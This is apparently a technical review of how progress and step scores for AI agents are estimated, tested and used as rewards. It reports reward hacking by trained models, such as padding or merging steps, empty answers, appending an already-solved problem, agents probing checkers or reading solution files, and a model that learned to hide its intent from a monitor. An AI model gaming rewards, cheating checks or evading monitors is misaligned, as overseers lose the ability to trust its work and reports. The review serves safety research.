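$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The policy that does this best multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's advantage:

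$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms turns this round and gives the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Oh and colleagues call this quantity progress advantage. Suppose the shop's agent converted the garbled letters half the time before training and now converts them three times out of four, deleting them otherwise. Converting scores $\beta\log(0.75/0.5) = +0.41\beta$ and deleting scores $\beta\log(0.25/0.5) = -0.69\beta$. Because $\beta$ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the ranking. Computing the score needs no labels and only one pass through each of two networks, but the overseer must have the probabilities from both, and developers often don't release the reference network.

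This advantage differs slightly from the one defined earlier because it includes the penalty as well as the reward, so its average over the policy's own actions is positive instead of zero. The formula is exact only if training found the best possible policy, which Oh and colleagues concede is hard to check for public models. Many current training methods have no explicit penalty and limit the size of each update instead. The paper shows that such a limit keeps the new policy close to the old one, but closeness alone does not make the log-ratio equal the advantage. For these methods, the score is justified by how well it works in practice.

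A more serious limitation is that the score reflects only the reward used in training. If the shop had rewarded passing tests and the agent had learned to delete orders three times out of four, deletion would get the +0.41, so an overseer looking for reward hacking would be using a score that favours it.

The method's results are promising but uneven. Oh and colleagues had agents attempt each task eight times and used the score to choose one attempt. This raised the average success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, across four benchmarks from 54.7 percent for a random attempt to 62.1 percent. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 67.5 percent. Most of the gain came from online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, choosing by score did no better than running the agent once with its most probable output at each point, and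 on one it did worse.

They also used the score to predict whether a run would succeed, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted as a judge. The table shows the AUROC of each on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Agent | Airline: judge | Airline: log-ratio | Retail: judge | Retail: log-ratio |
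|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.519 | 0.739 | 0.864 | 0.715 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.715 | 0.799 | 0.656 | 0.664 |

The paper's introduction claims a substantially higher AUROC than every other method, including the judge, but the judge was better in four of the eight comparisons. It did best in the retail tasks, which had 114 runs per agent, compared with 50 in the airline tasks. With 50 runs, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1. The paper's results also use the best way of combining token scores for each task, which somewhat inflates the method's performance, although the paper reports that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods compared.

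In a smaller experiment, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, so they knew the true reference, and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. With the true reference, they chose a successful attempt every time. When they substituted the base model from which the reference came, they beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. On a game where moves go wrong at random, all three references tested helped about equally, and all fell well short of a perfect choice. The score rates decisions, so it doesn't distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one if their decisions were equally good.

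### Agreement with a reference policy

These methods are hard to compare because researchers usually judge a step score by training an agent on it, and the result also depends on how they trained the agent. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores directly. For a given state, a score does well if it ranks several possible actions in the same order as the action-values of a strong reference policy.

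One study compared 21 methods in four environments, using six language models with public weights, in more than 1,200 experiments. Simple prompting consistently did better than recent specialised methods. Methods of the same family performed similarly, and these patterns held across model sizes and observation types. Anyone proposing a new step score should therefore first show that it beats simple prompting. The finding doesn't conflict with the airline results above, because ranking the actions available in one state is a different task from predicting which runs will succeed.

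Agreement with a strong reference doesn't show that a score suits a weaker agent. Suppose the reference would succeed with probability 0.95 after a difficult shortcut and 0.90 after a slower, safer action, while a weaker agent would succeed with probability 0.2 after the shortcut and 0.6 after the safer action. A score that ranks the shortcut higher matches the reference's ranking perfectly but steers the weaker agent toward the action less likely to work for it.

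A score can also rank actions correctly while getting their values wrong. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8 to actions whose true values are 0.3 and 0.1, a live alarm set to go off below 0.5 would stay silent. The reference's action-values are only as good as the outcome check they are based on. The test also uses a fixed set of actions, while an agent in training keeps producing new ones.

### Robots that fail on camera

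These errors are easier to see in robotics, because anyone watching the video can usually tell whether the robot did the job. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can score such videos without being given object positions. Lee and colleagues had 22 of them rate complete robot runs from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most public robot data shows successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to construct failures to train their own models. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot and changed the instruction to one that the video satisfied only partly or not at all. They also cut successful videos short. This gave them 45,072 training examples, and they kept 2,831 that a person had checked for testing.

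Their eight-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.665 levels, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. GPT-5 mini's rank may be inflated, because it had filtered the constructed examples and rejected those whose score it disagreed with. The human checkers also saw its reasoning before they decided. On real runs that people had scored independently, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of an eight-billion-parameter model with no special training.

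The constructed failures may have a similar problem. Leaving them out of training raised the overall error of Lee and colleagues' smaller model from 0.845 to 1.450, but barely changed its error on the real, human-scored runs (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). They conclude that the constructed examples broaden the model's coverage. It is also possible that these examples mainly help the model recognise constructed failures, since the rest of the test set contains many of the same kind.

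An average error also doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained to judge robots' progress, gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description of the second video stopped just before the robot took hold. The false positive is usually the worse error in training, because it rewards failure, while the false negative withholds a reward for success.

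In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate scores led to robots that performed better, with a correlation of 0.83. They then trained a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each. The arm began with success rates of 5 and 10 percent, and rewards from a person raised these to 75 and 90 percent. Their model's scores raised them to 50 and 80 percent, and Gemini's scores raised them to 10 and 45 percent.

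Memmel and colleagues argue that such mistakes all occur because a model that knows what the robot is supposed to do tends to describe the video as if the robot were doing it. They therefore use two calls to the model. In the first, the model describes the video, given a list of the objects in the scene but not the instruction. In the second, it reads the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores the description against that.

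Kendall's τ measures the effect by comparing pairs of runs. It is +1 when a score always puts the better run first and 0 when the score does no better than chance. On an outside benchmark, direct prompting reached 0.486. Splitting the job and adding a success criterion without the list of objects lowered this to 0.457, because the description often left out what mattered. Including the list raised it to 0.626. The gain over direct prompting was smaller with GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model.

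The split also makes scoring slower and more expensive, and it can't measure things that are hard to put into words, such as an exact distance. The describing model also sees the entire video at once, which is fine for scoring a finished run, but a live monitor has to judge a run before it ends.

A common test can entirely miss the tendency to see progress in failures. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task and use the probability of the word "True" as the score. They measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames in successful runs. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.942 on their own benchmark. The test relies on later frames in a successful run nearly always showing more progress, so a score that simply rose with each frame would get a perfect 1. The researchers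 warn that this measure alone can't show whether the score follows the instruction.

The same method looks much weaker on runs that include failures. Memmel and colleagues tested it on 27 successes and 27 failures they had collected. It reached a Kendall's τ of 0.24, against 0.67 for their own method and 0.44 for direct prompting. When they used it to train a robot to put fruit in a bowl, it gave high rewards to both successful and failed runs, and the robot's success rate fell from 10 percent to 5. With rewards from their own method, the success rate reached 100 percent in about 90 minutes. The evidence is limited to one task and a small benchmark, both from the developers of a competing method, but the errors they describe match those that Lee and colleagues found in a different model.

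The two groups also reached different conclusions about whether the "True" probability depends on the instruction. Both scored videos against the correct instructions and against wrong ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues found that correct pairs stood out, while Memmel and colleagues found that the method gave substantial scores to wrong pairs as well. The findings may be compatible, because Chen, Harrison and colleagues rescaled their table so that every row and column added up to one. This shows whether the correct pair scores higher than the others but removes the overall level of the scores. A wrong pair can rank below the correct one and still score high enough to count as progress.

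Recovery is harder to test than failure because few datasets mark when a mistake begins and ends. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 runs of a robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles, and marked errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects frame by frame. The bottle runs contain 400 such errors, but the parcel runs contain only 18, lasting about 15 seconds in total, so the parcel runs provide little evidence about mistakes.

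A rule sets the target progress values in this benchmark. They rise steadily within each stage of the task, fall during an error no faster than they were rising before, and then climb to the end of the stage. If progress has reached 0.5 and was rising by 0.002 per frame when a 60-frame error begins, the target falls to 0.38, whether the robot dropped the bottle within easy reach or almost knocked it off the table. A model that matches these targets has learned when things go wrong, but not how much the mistake reduced the chance of success. Because every run in the dataset ends in success, the benchmark also can't be used to test whether a model recognises a mistake from which the robot never recovers.

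Wang and colleagues also describe an error that occurs when two stages look alike. If a frame could come from either 0.2 or 0.9 of the way through a task, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict a value in between, such as 0.55, which matches neither. Their model predicts a probability for each level of progress, keeps a memory of earlier frames, and reports the peak nearest to its previous estimate. It had lower errors than an earlier method on both tasks. Choosing the nearest peak makes the estimate steadier, but if the previous estimate was at the wrong stage, it may also keep the next one near the wrong peak.

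### A test procedure

A useful test of the estimate needs finished runs by the agent it will be used with, and an outcome check stricter than the estimate. For that check, the shop's overseers could compare every migrated order with the old database. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* proposes a good set of measures for such runs, including AUROC, calibration error and the share of high-scoring runs that fail.

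Calibration comes first if the score is supposed to be a probability. The overseers pick one random moment from each run, because 100 moments from the same run share a single outcome and amount to little more than one observation. They group the moments by score and compare the average score $\bar{v}_b$ in each group $b$ with the share $\bar{y}_b$ of its runs that succeeded. With $n_b$ of the $n$ moments in group $b$, the expected calibration error is

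$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{v}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

In a group of 200 moments with scores near 0.8, a success rate from about 0.74 to 0.86 is compatible with good calibration. If the score is a share of tests passed or a rating from 1 to 5, the overseers first have to use separate runs to measure how often each level leads to success. They also need AUROC, because an estimate that gives every run the average success rate has almost no calibration error but doesn't separate good runs from bad ones.

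Failed runs need a separate test, because a few failures with high scores barely change an average. If none of 60 high-scoring runs fails, the true failure rate among such runs could still be as high as 5 percent. Overseers can make the test harder by causing failures on purpose, for example by deleting the 300 orders in a copy of the shop's system and seeing whether the estimate falls. They could also pair a successful run with the wrong instruction, as both robotics groups did, and check the score itself as well as its rank.

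Evaluators can test recovery by introducing a mistake at a known step and recording the estimate before the mistake, after it and after the repair. Roll-outs suit this test because only three states need them. Fifty from each state are enough to reveal changes of about 0.2, and they show how much the mistake mattered, so evaluators don't have to rely on a rule about how far progress should fall.

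Some test tasks should not appear at all in the data used to build the estimate, since accuracy can vary widely between settings. GPT-5's average error in Lee and colleagues' benchmark ranged from less than 0.3 levels on one group of robot videos to almost 1.4 on another. A different agent also reaches unfamiliar states. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) trained a step scorer on one small language model's attempts and found that it helped other agents too, but less. If the estimate will serve as a reward, the overseers should include runs from partly trained versions of the agent, as *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* does.

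The last test is to select runs by score and check whether they succeed. Suppose one run in 100 contains a trick that fails the task but gets the highest possible score. With a single run per task, the trick causes 1 percent of runs to fail and hardly affects any average. If the overseers take the highest-scoring of eight runs, they select one with the trick about 8 percent of the time, and with 128 runs, about 72 percent. They should increase the number of runs step by step and apply the strict outcome check to the ones selected. If the top score keeps rising while the success rate stalls or falls, the estimate is unsafe to use for selecting runs.

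During training, an agent can find tricks that never appear in ordinary attempts, so an estimate that passes this test may still fail as a reward. Because value depends on the policy, the overseers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the agent.

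## Training an agent on the estimate

When an estimate serves as a reward, the agent changes its behaviour to raise the estimate, and the estimate may be wrong for the new behaviour. With process reward models, which score individual steps, the score kept rising in both household games and mathematics while the agent's work stopped improving or got worse.

### How the score and the goal come apart

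A step scorer usually learns from runs that the agent produced before being trained on the scorer's scores. The scorer overrates some steps in those runs and underrates others, and these errors may nearly cancel. Training then makes high-scoring steps more likely, so the agent repeats behaviour that the scorer overrates and gives up behaviour that it underrates, and the errors no longer cancel. The agent also begins to do things that were rare or absent in the original runs, and nobody has checked how well the scorer rates them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that superficial features that once accompanied good work tend to dominate the score for such new behaviour.

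The shop's agent can convert, delete or ignore the 300 garbled orders. As before, converting them leads to a correct migration in 90 percent of runs, and deleting them does in 10 percent. Suppose that ignoring them never leads to one, and that a scorer misled by the tests gives 0.9 for converting, 1.0 for deleting and 0 for ignoring. Before training, the agent ignores the orders in 60 percent of runs, converts them in 38 percent and deletes them in 2 percent. Each round of training multiplies the probability of a behaviour $b$ by $e^{S(b)}$, where $S(b)$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

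| Rounds of training | Runs that delete the orders | Average score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 51% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Before training, the average score is only 0.02 above the true success rate, so a calibration test would barely detect a problem. For the first six rounds, the agent mostly learns to stop ignoring the orders, and the scorer correctly gives this a higher score. After that, almost the only choice left is between converting and deleting, and the scorer gives the wrong one a higher score.

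The same pattern holds more generally. Let $V$ be a behaviour's true chance of success and $e = S - V$ the scorer's error. A small update of size $\eta$ changes the average success rate by about

$$\eta\left[\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, e)\right]$$

The variance can't be negative, and it is large while the agent's behaviour still varies widely in quality. The covariance is negative if the scorer overrates bad behaviour more than good. Training removes the plainly bad behaviour first, which shrinks the variance, so a negative covariance can then outweigh it. When the shop's agent converts and deletes equally often, the variance is 0.16 and the covariance is −0.18, so the success rate falls.

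Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. With $J$ for these expected totals, every pair of policies under consideration must satisfy

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \ge J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

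The shop's scorer fails this test because the policy after 60 rounds has a higher score but a lower success rate than the policy after six. It would pass if the agent could only ignore or convert the orders. The test is very hard to pass when the agent can mix its actions in any proportions, because the proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does if neither reward is constant. Potential-based shaping preserves that ranking.

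The definition asks whether a harmful exchange exists, and leaves open whether training will find it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how the decline sets in for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. They measured how far a policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old one's, taken over the new policy's outputs. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the large model's score during reinforcement learning roughly followed

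$$R(d) = d\,(k_1 - k_2 \ln d)$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants fitted to each experiment. This curve peaks at $d = e^{k_1/k_2 - 1}$ and then falls, while the smaller model's score goes on rising. Larger reward models delayed the decline without preventing it, as Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, note in their review of this work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton scored complete answers, so later researchers had to find out whether scoring each step would avoid the problem.

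### An agent that got worse as its step scores rose

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and the agent has at most 30 actions. The step scorer, a model of the same size, learned to predict the average outcome of all roll-outs that took a given action in a given state.

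With a scorer trained on 10,000 roll-outs, the agent improved at first. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, from 82 percent to 70 percent, while the step reward kept rising. The reward also rose on validation data, so the agent had learned a habit that the scorer overrated in general, rather than memorising scoring flaws specific to the training games.

More data should help, since the scorer would have seen more of what the agent might do. Choudhury also trained a scorer on 70,000 roll-outs, but the discussion of reward hacking includes the curve only for 10,000, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped. A related experiment offers indirect evidence. In another run with 10,000 roll-outs, the success rate dropped from 64 percent to 32 percent before recovering. Choudhury then replaced half of each training label with an advantage under a separate reference policy,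 estimated from 70,000 roll-outs. Success rose steadily to 82 percent, well above the reference policy's 65 percent. The improvement could come from the extra data, the different policy behind the labels, or both.

An overseer would like to detect the decline without measuring success. Choudhury trained several scorers on separate parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the agent reached unfamiliar states, but the scores all rose together. Scorers trained on the same agent's runs can easily make the same errors, because behaviour that was rare in those runs is rare in every part of them. Agreement among such scorers is therefore weak evidence that the agent is still improving.

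### Padding, merging and leaving out steps

A reward for steps has to combine their scores, and the rule for doing so can itself teach bad habits. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Their scorer, a 14-billion-parameter language model, judged each step and then gave a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In one version, a solution with $k$ approved steps out of $n$ received

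$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Suppose three of five steps are good, a share of 0.6. If the model adds five trivial but correct steps, the share becomes 8/10 = 0.8. The reward rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, although the work is no better.

GRPO can magnify this small incentive. Suppose all the attempts in a group have the wrong answer, and half of them are padded in this way. If the rewards are 0.32 with padding and 0.24 without, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.04. GRPO therefore gives the padded attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The model gets as strong a push towards padding as it would towards correct answers in a group where half the attempts were correct.

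Rahman and colleagues observed this kind of step inflation. In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, after it had begun to split simple additions into several calculations. The reward kept rising, but the final accuracy was the lowest among the four reward designs they compared.

Another design gave credit or blame only to steps whose individual judgement matched the result of the whole attempt. It also led to increasingly long solutions when nothing penalised the number of steps. The scorer had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Even so, this design had the highest average accuracy on three test sets, at 44.0 percent, compared with about 41 percent for a reward based on the verdict alone.

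The model learned the opposite habit, putting its entire solution into one step, under a rule that divides each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution. Each step of a correct ten-step solution then has a reward of 0.1, while the only step of a correct one-step solution has a reward of 1. The rule subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group from each step's reward, then credits each step with its own result plus those of the steps after it. If 15 attempts have ten correct steps and one attempt has a single correct step, the average is 16/151, or about 0.106. Before a final rescaling, the single step gets 1 − 0.106 = 0.89, while the first step of a ten-step solution gets 1 − 10 × 0.106 = −0.06.

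Relying on the verdict alone avoids these incentives to add or merge steps, but the model can still exploit the scorer. When Rahman and colleagues put no limits on the form of an answer, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one it had already solved. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks. With both step-by-step scorers, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the tests fell to almost zero. With a scorer that judged only the final answer, the same collapse took about 400 training steps.

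Another experiment rewarded agreement, counting the most common answer among 16 attempts as correct. For about 150 steps, this worked as well as checking against the true answers. Then the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Other training methods score a solution by its weakest step, so every additional step risks lowering the score. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5 percent of good steps, each independently, a perfect 20-step solution passes only 36 percent of the time, while a single harmless sentence passes 95 percent of the time.

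Tiwari and colleagues saw the extreme result of such a rule when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a step scorer as the only source of reward. One of their scorers had learned to find the first wrong step, and they used the lowest score it gave any step as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model now answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Setlur and colleagues' agent learned a similar empty opening step when they rewarded it for value, but here the scorer gave the sentence a high score because it contained no error.

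Their other scorer estimated the probability of success, and they used its estimate after the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. To find out what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to held-out problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. About 43 percent of the gain was therefore due to wording. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't show better reasoning, since almost all of the answers were still wrong.

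The set-up made this result more likely. A small model working on very hard problems produces few correct solutions for training to reinforce, so even a slight preference for a certain style can determine what it learns. The experiment shows that step scores can rise without any gain in ability. It is weaker evidence about training on tasks the agent can already solve fairly often.

### The labels matter as well as the rule

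Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, kept the rule fixed and varied how the scorer was trained. They trained two scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematical solutions. The supervised scorer learned from human labels for each step. The unsupervised scorer learned from a language model's estimates of where the first error was. They made these estimates more reliable by having the language model consider several solutions together. They trained three policies with each scorer, using an approximation of the weakest-step rule.

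With the supervised scorer, all three policies collapsed into writing empty or nearly empty answers, which the scorer gave a reward of about 0.65. One collapsed after about 30 iterations, another after fewer than 50, and the smallest after several hundred. With the unsupervised scorer, two policies completed all 532 iterations without any sign of reward hacking. The third collapsed after about 100 iterations and wrote only a correct first step, which the scorer typically gave more than 0.9.

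Where training with the unsupervised scorer lasted, it also produced good results. On three test sets, the smallest policy's average accuracy was about four points higher than that of the same model trained on correct final answers.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer with the supervised method, but on labels that the unsupervised scorer had produced. With this scorer, the policy stopped writing empty answers and learned to put a complete solution into one long step. This is still reward hacking, but it leaves a solution to read. They conclude that the pattern of the labels mattered more than the training method. They don't yet know what makes the unsupervised labels more robust, and they tested the third scorer with only one of the policies.

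They acknowledge that their unsupervised scorer may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones. An overseer who chose a scorer only by how well it finds mistakes in existing solutions could therefore choose one that fails sooner in training.

### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies tested in these studies all keep the scorer as a reward, whereas MONA, another approach, withholds reward for an action's later results. Of the tested remedies, retraining the scorer has the most direct support for agents. Choudhury repeatedly collected new roll-outs, trained a new scorer on them and then continued training the agent. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, then 85.8, then 88.1 percent. Within each cycle the rate levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the agent exploiting the current scorer, and it rose again with a new one. Choudhury did not compare this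 with training the agent for just as long on the old scorer, so we don't know exactly how much retraining contributed.

In the shop example, new runs help because they contain more deletions. The agent deletes the orders in 2 percent of runs at first and in 9 percent after six rounds, so 10,000 new runs would contain about 900 deletions instead of 200. A strict outcome check would show that most of the runs with deletions fail, and the new scorer would learn to rate deletion low. But if the overseers judged the new runs by the twenty tests, the new scorer would learn the same mistake as the old one.

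Retraining also takes many roll-outs. The paper gives 10,000 per cycle in one place and 70,000 in another for the same first-cycle result. These agents took 12 to 15 actions per roll-out on average, so even the lower figure means more than 100,000 actions per cycle. That is practical in a text game but could be prohibitive if each roll-out takes hours.

Another remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from an earlier policy, near which the scorer is more reliable. In the shop example, this is equivalent to choosing when to stop training. As in Oh and colleagues' method, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is a reweighting of the starting policy, here by $e^{S(b)/\beta}$, which is exactly the policy after $1/\beta$ rounds. A penalty of $\beta = 1/6$ gives the best row of the table and $\beta = 1/60$ gives the worst, but the overseers can tell which is better only by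 measuring true success. A penalty relative to the most recent policy doesn't limit the total change, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The experiments are consistent with this. Choudhury penalised distance from the policy at the start of each cycle, and success still fell by 12 points. Gadetsky and colleagues penalised distance from the starting policy with a coefficient of 0.001, which didn't prevent the collapses. Neither study reports varying the strength of the penalty, so a stronger one might have worked. But it would also have held back useful changes, because the penalty applies to every departure from the earlier policy.

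Format rules require far fewer resources. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward unless a solution had exactly one answer in the required place and nothing after it, which eliminated appended problems. With these rules, the verdict-only reward led to an average accuracy of 47.4 percent on six test sets, compared with 43.9 percent for training on the true answers. But a format rule blocks only a trick that someone has thought of. Padded solutions obeyed all the rules, and a trivial step is hard to distinguish automatically from a necessary one. A penalty on the number of steps discourages padding, but may also discourage careful work on problems that need many steps.

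Basing part of the reward on real outcomes should address the cause more directly. Following advice from earlier researchers, Gadetsky and colleagues supplemented the scorer's reward with one for a correct final answer on 10 percent of the problems. This didn't reliably delay the collapse, and in one comparison the smallest policy collapsed earlier with the outcome reward than without it.

So little anchoring may fail because an empty answer can still earn more than an honest solution. Suppose the scorer gives honest solutions an average of 0.4 and an empty answer 0.65, and that honest solutions are correct 70 percent of the time and the empty answer never is. With outcomes on 10 percent of problems, an honest solution earns 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.47 on average, still less than the empty answer. Outcomes would have to cover about 36 percent of problems before honest solutions earned more. Gadetsky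 and colleagues likewise suggest that a larger share or a different weighting might change the result. In Setlur and colleagues' more successful experiments, every attempt had an outcome reward, and progress was added to it. The verdict in step inflation had a 60 percent weight, but it came from the same scorer as the step judgements, so it did not provide this kind of anchor.

Early stopping uses outcomes without putting them into the reward. The overseers save copies of the agent during training, measure how often each succeeds on held-out tasks, and keep the best. For Choudhury's agent, this would have preserved the 82 percent success rate. Early stopping works only if a good copy exists. Gadetsky and colleagues saved a copy every 50 iterations, but two of their policies collapsed so quickly under the supervised scorer alone that there was nothing to evaluate.

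Held-out tests also have to be large enough to show a decline. With 134 tasks, the size of the harder ALFWorld test set, the difference between success rates of 82 and 70 percent is about 2.3 standard errors, and a fall of four points would be too small to distinguish from noise. Choosing the copy with the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that copy is, so the overseers need a second set of tasks to measure its real performance.

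Sudden collapses are easier to catch than gradual declines. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, the reward and the distance from the starting policy jumped while answers became much shorter, and a program can monitor all three with almost no computation. A gradual decline like that of Choudhury's agent may show none of these signs.

### When the agent exploits the outcome check

Anchoring and early stopping both fail if the agent can cheat the outcome check. Agents with hours of access to files and tools have many chances to try. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software on 20 long programming tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Each combination attempted each task five times, with two to ten hours per attempt, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination solved more than 30 percent of the tasks.

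Agents tried to exploit the environment or the checks in 13.8 percent of runs (about 180). A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run scoring 0.3 or higher counts as an attempt. Attempts include probing the checking program, reading a solution file or drafting a way round the checks. At 0.85 or higher, the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. An exploit counts as successful only if the work also passed.

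The 13.8 percent figure includes attempts that the agent abandoned or that the checks caught, so it isn't the rate at which cheating succeeded. It also depends on a language model's judgement. But these tasks were harder to cheat on than most. Agents could use visible tests while working, but stricter hidden tests decided the result. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had another agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and they revised any task where it succeeded. They cite an earlier finding that more than 15 percent of the tasks in five other benchmarks had checks that an agent could cheat.

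These were evaluations, so the agents learned nothing from the results. In training, an exploit becomes more likely when it earns the reward, and less likely when the checks catch it and other attempts succeed. The influence of exploits on training depends on how often honest work succeeds. If honest work earns the reward in 20 percent of runs and exploits earn it in 2 percent, one in eleven rewarded runs reinforces an exploit. If honest work also succeeds in only 2 percent, half of the rewarded runs do. An occasional exploit can therefore most easily come to dominate the agent's behavior on hard tasks, where overseers most need a reliable outcome check.

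Overseers could add a monitor and penalise the runs it flags. However, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model strongly penalised for reasoning that a monitor flagged learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat. Removing flagged runs from the training data is milder, but it can create some of the same pressure, because the exploits that remain in the data are the ones the monitor missed.

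## Training on the overseer's forecast instead of later results

An agent can prepare an exploit long before the exploit brings any reward. Suppose the shop has its agent write the twenty tests before moving the orders. If the agent leaves out a test that counts the orders, it can later delete the 300 garbled ones and still pass all twenty tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn to leave out that test even though nobody rewards the omission itself.

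*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Google DeepMind that trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores what actually happens after the step, but the overseer thinks ahead when giving approval. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in a blog post that they want agents whose long-term plans people can predict, without assuming that people will notice bad behaviour.

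The method targets multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough alone. The agent gains nothing by leaving out the order count unless it later deletes orders, and deleting orders makes a test fail unless the agent left out the count. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the reply highly. A step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives, so even a long, elaborate program written in one reply is a single step.

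Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can corrupt the checks on later ones, and a long run can reach situations that no overseer understands.

### Approval in place of later reward

The idea goes back to approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate highest on reflection. A goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function, which scores outcomes. If an action scores well for reasons the operator can't follow, the goal-directed agent takes it, but the approval-directed agent does so only if the operator would still rate it highly.

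MONA turns this into a training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right] \right)$$

MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may deliberate for weeks or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at what the action led to. In practice, designers split each finished run into single steps, add the approval to each step, and apply the usual training update.

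Scoring every step is not enough to get this effect if training adds up the scores of all later steps, because an early step still gets credit for the hack it made possible. Potential-based shaping doesn't help either. It leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy is a hack, while MONA is meant to change which policy is best.

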